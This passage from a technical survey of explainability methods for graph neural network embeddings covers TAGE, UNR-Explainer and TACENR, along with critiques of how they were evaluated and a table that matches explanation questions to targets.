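| Distance (lower is better) | 4.47 | 3.16 | B |
| Inner product | 15 | 30 | B |

Subgraph A's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the full embedding, but B's is closer to it in distance. With sum pooling, adding nodes usually makes the embedding longer, so distance and inner product tend to favour large subgraphs. Cosine similarity is the natural choice if people will later compare the embeddings by angle.

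Requiring a connected subgraph can also distort the explanation. If an embedding depends on two chemical groups at opposite ends of a molecule, a connected explanation must either omit one of them or include the irrelevant chain between them.

*Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis* (2025) argues against explaining an embedding by a single most important subgraph, because an embedding records many aspects of a graph and naming one subgraph neglects the rest. It proposes identifying which kinds of pattern the embedding captures, such as cliques (groups of nodes that are all linked to one another). This is useful for understanding the encoder in general, but a subgraph may still be preferable for justifying one result, because it points to particular atoms and bonds.

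### Which edges matter for the dimensions a later task uses?

A company may train one encoder and use its embeddings for dozens of classifiers, each relying on different coordinates. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces TAGE, an explainer that can be trained once and then applied to any of these tasks.

To explain a prediction, TAGE first differentiates the classifier's highest class probability with respect to the embedding. After rescaling the gradient and setting its negative entries to zero, it has a condition vector $p$, with one number for each dimension. A large entry marks a dimension that raises the probability. A small neural network then scores the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ from their embeddings and the condition vector:

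$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j] \otimes \sigma(f(p))\big).$$

The brackets join the two embeddings into one vector, $f$ is a learned linear map that takes $p$ to a vector of the same length, $\sigma$ is an activation function and $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry. When the task concerns a single node, the network also takes that node's embedding as input.

Training uses no labels or classifiers. TAGE draws random condition vectors from a Laplace distribution, so that most entries are close to zero, and keeps the high-scoring edges. A contrastive loss then rewards the explainer if the subgraph's embedding matches that of its own graph better than those of other graphs, on the dimensions the vector selects. Another term penalises large subgraphs. (One of the two printed versions of the contrastive loss lacks a minus sign, so minimising it exactly as written would push matching embeddings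 apart.)

#### Results on molecules, proteins and shops

Xie and colleagues mainly compared their method with PGExplainer, which needs separate training for each task. For the molecules, they trained a five-layer graph isomorphism network on two million unlabelled examples and added a classifier for each property. They compared explanations of similar size by fidelity, which is the drop in the predicted class's probability after the highlighted part is removed.

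| Property | PGExplainer, trained on this property | PGExplainer, trained on another property | TAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (blocks an enzyme) | 0.252 | −0.151 to 0.026 | 0.378 |
| HIV (inhibits the virus) | 0.473 | −0.060 to 0.013 | 0.595 |
| BBBP (enters the brain) | 0.182 | −0.252 to 0.001 | 0.193 |
| SIDER (side effects) | 0.444 | −0.009 to 0.012 | 0.521 |

An explainer trained for one property was useless for the others, while TAGE did at least as well as the specialised explainers on all four properties. It also did better on five protein tasks and three tasks from an online shop. TAGE would need an estimated 0.83 days of computing time for all 121 tasks in the protein data, compared with 10.7 days for PGExplainer and 28 days for GNNExplainer.

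The lead may be partly due to PGExplainer being poorly trained. In the shop data, an explainer trained on buyers had a fidelity of 0.55 on sellers, compared with 0.32 for the one trained on sellers. The fidelities also vary widely between graphs, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.32 for TAGE on the molecules. For every method, the researchers reported only the class with the higher fidelity, so an explainer that fails on the other class can still look good.

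Xie and colleagues think TAGE does better because very different embeddings can lead to the same prediction. Matching the embedding therefore constrains the explainer more than matching the prediction does. But Yin and colleagues' Direct-Align also matches embeddings, and on one dataset it ranked edges worse than chance.

#### When a plain gradient is enough

If the classifier is available, this question can already be answered with the edge gradients of its class probability. They weight each dimension by its importance to the task, as the condition vector does, and require no training. TAGE is worth training only if it does better than these gradients. Xie and colleagues ran GradCAM and DeepLIFT, neither of which requires training, but claim an advantage only over other trained explainers.

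Edge gradients also keep the negative entries that TAGE removes. If a task's gradient is $(0.3, -0.6)$, TAGE's condition vector ignores the second dimension, although the prediction is twice as sensitive to it as to the first. TAGE can then miss an edge that supports the prediction by lowering that dimension.

TAGE also works without a classifier if one entry of the condition vector is set to 1 and the rest to 0. In Xie and colleagues' pictures of molecules, different dimensions highlighted different substructures. This is useful for exploring an encoder, but like any explanation of single coordinates, it depends on the choice of axes and can't explain an embedding as a whole.

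### What would change this node's nearest neighbours?

Recommendations and clusters often depend only on which embeddings are closest. An embedding can move a long way and keep the same neighbours, or move slightly and lose them. Kang and colleagues therefore define the importance of a set of edges $S$ as the share of a node's $k$ nearest neighbours that it loses when those edges are removed or weakened:

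$$\mathrm{Importance}(S) = \frac{\lvert N_k(G) \setminus N_k(G - S) \rvert}{k}.$$

$N_k(G)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. If the five nearest nodes are a, b, c, d and e, and removing two edges changes them to a, b, f, g and h, the importance is 3/5.

Gradients can't be applied to this number directly. It changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. UNR-Explainer searches for a small set of edges instead:

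1. Start at the node to be explained and add neighbouring edges one at a time. Prefer edges that led to high importance in earlier attempts, but sometimes try others.
2. With a probability of 0.2 at each step, return to the starting node, so that the set doesn't become one long path.
3. Remove the chosen edges, recompute the embeddings and measure the importance.
4. Stop when every neighbour has changed or after 1,000 attempts. Of the sets with the highest importance, return the smallest.

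#### How much of the improvement is real

The table compares UNR-Explainer with TAGE and with one or two random edges next to the node. It gives the average importance, with the average number of edges in brackets. TAGE ran without a classifier.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random adjacent edge | 0.47 (1.0) | 0.55 (1.0) | 0.62 (1.0) |
| Up to two random adjacent edges | 0.66 (2.0) | 0.71 (1.6) | 0.72 (1.5) |
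| TAGE | 0.48 (5.4) | 0.49 (3.7) | 0.27 (11.8) |
| UNR-Explainer | 0.96 (3.8) | 0.91 (2.8) | 0.90 (3.7) |

UNR-Explainer scores clearly best, but it is the only method that optimises the measure reported in the table. TAGE looks for edges that preserve the embedding, so there is little reason to expect it to score well. The comparison with random edges is more useful. Removing just one random edge replaced about half of the nearest neighbours, so even a fairly high importance is weak evidence that a particular edge matters more than others.

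Removing UNR-Explainer's edges had a larger effect than removing random ones on measures that the search did not optimise, but the effect on link prediction was small. On Cora, 87% of a node's 20 nearest neighbours originally belonged to its own cluster. This fell to 32% after removing UNR-Explainer's edges and to 52% after removing two random adjacent edges. In link prediction, UNR-Explainer's edges scored 0.051 on a measure of how often the predictions changed, compared with 0.021 for the two random edges.

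On synthetic graphs with house motifs, 92% of the nodes or edges the method selected were correct, and it recovered 29% of the correct ones. Picking two random adjacent edges did slightly better on both counts, with 94% and 31%. Most edges next to a motif node belong to the motif, so this dataset is a poor test for telling a good method from a random one.

Kang and colleagues also applied the method to a co-authorship network, where it can identify the links that keep a researcher in a cluster. Caglar Gulcehre was originally in the same cluster as Yoshua Bengio, who is known for work on deep learning. Removing the co-authorships the method selected moved Gulcehre to the cluster of Nicolas Heess, who works on reinforcement learning.

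#### Small movements and moving neighbours

Importance counts how many neighbours change, regardless of how far anything moved. If the fifth and sixth nearest nodes are almost equally close, a trivial change can swap them and add 0.2 to the importance for $k = 5$. Each swap counts less with a larger $k$. Reporting the distance the node moved also helps.

Removing an edge can also move a node's neighbours, because it changes the embeddings of all nearby nodes. If the whole group moves together, its members remain neighbours and the measure shows no change. That is right for clustering, but not when a classifier uses the embedding's position.

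Kang and colleagues state an upper bound on importance that grows with the size of the network's weights, but the bound can't hold in general. In a one-layer ReLU network, making all the weights a thousand times smaller shrinks every embedding by the same factor. Each node's nearest neighbours in embedding space stay the same, and so does the importance, but the bound becomes at least a thousand times smaller.

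Someone who wants gradients can ask about one neighbour at a time. If node $a$ is a neighbour and node $b$ is just outside the group, a suitable target is

$$t = \lVert z - z_b \rVert^2 - \lVert z - z_a \rVert^2,$$

which is positive as long as $a$ is closer than $b$. Edges with large positive gradients help to keep $a$ ahead. This takes one backward pass, whereas UNR-Explainer needed an average of 4.6 seconds per node on Cora. But Kang and colleagues compared their method with no gradient-based scores, so it remains open how often the two would select the same edges.

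### Which attributes and structures shape this embedding?

Sometimes the useful answer isn't an edge at all. A node may be close to others because they have the same words, the same number of connections or a similar place in the network. *TACENR* looks for such properties by fitting a simple model to the similarities around one node $v$:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between $v$ and every other node, and select the most and the least similar ones.
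2. Describe the nodes by their attributes, by structural features such as degree and number of triangles, and by measures of proximity in the graph.
3. Fit a linear regression $g$ that predicts each similarity from these features $h_{v,u}$, by minimising

$$\sum_{u \in S_v} \Big(\cos(z_v, z_u) - g(h_{v,u})\Big)^2.$$

$S_v$ contains both the similar and the dissimilar nodes. The regression coefficients are the explanation. In the tests on encoders trained without labels, a mixture of 20% similar and 80% dissimilar nodes worked best.

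The printed definition of $h_{v,u}$ contains only the attributes and structure of $v$. These are the same for every $u$, so the regression could not estimate their effects. The method presumably uses the attributes of $u$ or the differences between the two nodes, and anyone who implements it from the formulas has to decide which to use.

This regression resembles contrastive corpus attribution in its use of similar and dissimilar nodes. However, contrastive corpus attribution differentiates through the encoder, whereas the regression only finds patterns in the encoder's output. If nodes with many triangles also have many connections, the regression may credit either property, regardless of which one the encoder responds to.

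#### What the regressions found

On synthetic graphs with house motifs, degree and triangles mattered most for nodes in the houses. For the other nodes, the main feature was a measure based on personalised PageRank, which reflects a node's position in the wider network. These patterns appeared for all five types of embedding tested and fit the way the data was made. On Cora, once the researchers included distance in the graph as a feature, it became one of the most influential for every encoder.

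The coefficients are more reliable when the regression fits well. The table gives the average squared error for encoders trained without labels. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

| Encoder | Cora | Protein interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 0.066 | 0.342 |
| Graph attention network | 0.047 | 0.862 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.070 | 0.410 |

An error of 0.862 means that the predicted similarity is typically off by about 0.9, so the coefficients for that encoder explain very little. Checking the error before reading the coefficients is easy and should be part of every explanation of this kind.

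The regression may fit well without determining the coefficients. It uses 10% of a graph's nodes, which is about 250 on Cora, where there are 1,433 word attributes. With more attributes than nodes, many sets of coefficients can fit the data equally well. Ridge and lasso regression are safer because they penalise large coefficients, which helps to determine which set to report. Their errors on Cora were similar to those of the plain version.

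The researchers also tested the method by adding random attributes, which it mostly ignored. They ran this test and a comparison with four other explainers on networks trained with labels. For encoders trained without labels, the evidence consists of the errors above and whether the selected features look plausible.

### Choosing the target

The norm is the right target when an embedding's length affects a result that people care about. For example, in a recommender that ranks items by inner product, an item with a long embedding gets a high score from every user whose embedding points in a similar direction. The norm's edge scores then show which connections make the item prominent. The same holds for nodes in a graph autoencoder that predicts links from inner products.

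| Question | Target | Way to get scores |
|---|---|---|
| Why are these two nodes similar? | Cosine similarity of their embeddings | Edge gradients or integrated gradients |
| Why is this graph more like one group than another? | Average similarity to one group minus that to the other | Edge gradients or integrated gradients |
| Which subgraph produces this embedding? | Match between the subgraph's embedding and the full one | Subgraph search, such as grXAI |
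| Which edges matter for a later task? | The task's class score | Edge gradients, or TAGE |
| What would change the nearest neighbours? | Share of neighbours replaced | UNR-Explainer |
| Why is this node a neighbour and not that one? | Difference between their squared distances | Edge gradients or integrated gradients |
| Which attributes and structures shape this embedding? | Similarity to near and distant nodes | Regression, as in TACENR |
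| Why is this embedding so long? | Norm | Edge gradients or integrated gradients |
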